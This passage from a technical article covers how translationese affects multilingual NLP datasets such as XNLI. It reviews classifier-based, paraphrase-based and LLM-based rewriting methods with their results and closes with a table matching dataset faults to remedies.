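| Round trip | 63.5 | 58.4 |
| Round trip, translationese removed | 64.9 | 60.1 |

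On original text, removing translationese recovered 1.4 of the 2.1 points lost by training on round-trip data. On round-trip text, it recovered 1.7 points, but accuracy remained 5.5 points below that of the model trained and tested on original text. Editing word vectors instead raised accuracy by only 0.4 to 0.7 points. The team concludes that a linear classifier can't detect all of translationese. Part of the remaining gap probably also comes from meaning lost in translation, which editing a vector can't restore.

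The experiment doesn't include training on original text and testing on translations, which is the combination that matters for translate-test. The models were also weak by 2022 standards, so the method might help a stronger model less.

### Rewriting the text

Other methods rewrite a translation to look more like original text. The main obstacle is a lack of training examples, because nobody has both a human translation and an original version of the same sentence in the same language. Jalota, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Translating away Translationese without Parallel Data*, got around this by searching European Parliament speeches for translated and original sentences with similar meanings. For example, their system paired the translated "I shall endeavour to be brief" with the original "I will try to be brief."

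The system learns to turn the first sentence of each pair into the second. Most translated sentences have no good match, so it also learns from unpaired ones. The training minimises

loss = 0.7 × errors on matched pairs + 0.3 × (unlikeness to original text + change in meaning)

The second term comes from a language model trained on original text, and the third comes from comparing sentence vectors. After rewriting, a detector's accuracy in English fell from 79.6% to between 52.9% and 57.3%, depending on the version of the method. In German it fell from 79.3% to between 59.5% and 63.5%.

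Some rewrites changed the meaning. One sentence supported Turkey's admission to the EU but added that "the Copenhagen criteria must be met." In one version's output, "the Copenhagen criteria" became "these," which only had to be "taken into account." An error like that could easily change an NLI label. Jalota and colleagues did not test the rewritten text on another task but recommend doing so.

In *Lost in Translationese?*, Wein and Schneider (2023) converted each translated sentence into a graph of its meaning and generated a new sentence from the graph. The graph represents events, things and the relations between them, but leaves out word order and most grammatical words. For example, "Now, however, he is to go before the courts once more" became "But now he will go to court once again."

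On 1,000 sentences, the type-token ratio rose from 0.089 to 0.100, and the number of connecting expressions such as *furthermore* and *in other words* fell from 461 to 348. Both changes are in the intended direction, but the new text was also 14% or 22% shorter, depending on which of Wein and Schneider's two counts is used. Shorter texts tend to have higher type-token ratios. Connecting expressions became only 4% to 12% less frequent per word.

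Annotators rated the rewritten sentences 3.34 out of 4 for keeping the meaning and 2.76 for fluency. The translations themselves scored 3.19 for fluency. Translating them into French and back made them less varied and added connecting expressions. Round-trip training data therefore helps on translated tests by resembling the test text rather than by removing translationese. Wein and Schneider did not measure the effect of their method on another task either.

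### Rewriting with large language models

Large language models are more fluent, and two studies have used them to rewrite training text. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 polish the reference translations used to train a translation model. Expert translators then ranked the output of three versions of the model.

| Training references | English to Chinese | German to English |
|---|---|---|
| Existing translations | 2.3 | 2.3 |
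| New translations by GPT-4 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Existing translations polished by GPT-4 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

Polishing worked better than asking GPT-4 for a new translation, so the improvement doesn't come merely from learning from a stronger model. A cheaper method, discarding the 20% of references that a language model found least predictable, also improved naturalness and translation quality, though discarding too many harmed both. But naturalness is part of the goal in translation, so these results don't show that polishing would help a classifier.

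*The Art of Asking* (2025), by Mora, Aryabumi and colleagues, covers a wider range of tasks. They translated real users' English prompts into 12 languages, up to 10,000 per language, and had Gemma 3 rewrite the translations to sound natural. Gemma then answered both the original and rewritten translations, and the team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on each set of prompts and answers. They also tried adapting the natural-sounding prompts to local culture.

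| Test | Translated prompts | Rewritten to sound natural | Also adapted to local culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global-MMLU (translated exams) | 52.5 | 53.1 | 57.9 |
| INCLUDE (native exams) | 47.0 | 46.9 | 50.8 |
| School maths | 56.2 | 56.5 | 66.0 |
| Difficult open-ended prompts, win rate | – | 57.7 | 65.7 |
| Creative writing, win rate | – | 63.8 | 66.1 |

The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the model's answer over the answer from the model trained on plain translations. Natural wording made almost no difference on the exams. If natural wording had removed a harmful mismatch with native text, scores on the native exams should have risen the most, but they fell by 0.1 points. Changing the content had a much larger effect.

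Natural wording seemed to improve open-ended writing, but the evidence has weaknesses. Mora and colleagues point out that the judge may favour translationese and that the non-English test prompts are translations. Their human evaluation covered only a model trained on a mix of culturally adapted and more difficult prompts, so it doesn't confirm the benefit of natural wording alone.

Rewriting for naturalness can also change the content. In the team's illustration, a German prompt about "Thanksgiving" becomes one about *Erntedankfest*, the German harvest festival, and the answer lists different dishes. This change may be fine for a chatbot, but in a labelled dataset it could make the label wrong.

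### Does fooling a detector remove the harmful cue?

A harmful cue can remain in a text even when a detector fails to find it. Jalota and colleagues tested their output with a detector trained on ordinary translations. Such a detector can fail because the rewritten text is unfamiliar, so a stricter test would train a new detector on that text. The detector's performance was close to chance, but the rewriting had moved the type-token ratio further from that of the originals, which gives some reason to doubt that the cue was gone. The ratio was 0.902 for the English originals, 0.896 for the translations, and 0.861 to 0.887 for the rewritten versions. Detectors can also rely on topic, so a lower detection score may mean only that the rewriting removed clues to the subject.

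Even a perfect detector of translated sentences would miss the problem most clearly linked to XNLI, because that problem lies in how the wording of two sentences relates. A premise with "children" and a hypothesis with "kids" can each read like original English. Rewriting each sentence separately could make the problem worse by changing "kids" to "youngsters."

A trace can also remain detectable without doing harm, as when *therefore* is equally common under every label. It is therefore better to test a remedy by repeating the earlier checks. If the remedy works, overlap by label and the predicted label shares should move towards their values on original text, and accuracy should improve on native items or on whatever text the system will receive.

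### Choosing a remedy

| Fault | Evidence from the checks | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Two fields have different words for the same thing | Overlap falls and the model predicts too few entailments | Translate the fields together, or train on round-trip text if the test set can't change |
| Translated examples mostly have one label | Origin alone predicts the label | Translate examples of every label |
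| An old cue survives translation | Single-field baselines beat chance in both versions | Rebalance or rewrite the original examples before translating them |
| Translation changes the right answer | Native speakers disagree with the official label | Correct the translation, relabel the item or drop it |
| A model trained on translations will receive native text | The gain shrinks on native items | Add native training examples, or try a correction such as that of Yu and colleagues |
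| A model's answers sound translated | Native readers prefer other wording | Polish the translated training text |
| The content doesn't suit local users | Native questions cover different subjects | Collect questions from speakers of the language |

The most direct remedy for a new dataset with related fields is to translate those fields together, because this prevents the mismatch instead of training a model to tolerate it. The same applies to a question and its passage or answer options. An LLM can do this if a single prompt includes the whole item and an instruction to use consistent terms.

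In joint translation, the translator may add information from the premise to the hypothesis, a risk that XNLI was designed to avoid. If the premise mentions a doctor and the hypothesis says "she left," the translation might become "the doctor left." Developers can detect such additions by having bilingual readers check a sample of hypotheses against the English. Joint translation also preserves any reliance on word overlap that the English data encourages. To reduce that reliance, developers need to add pairs in which the words match but the entailment fails, and translators should work on both sentences of those pairs together too.
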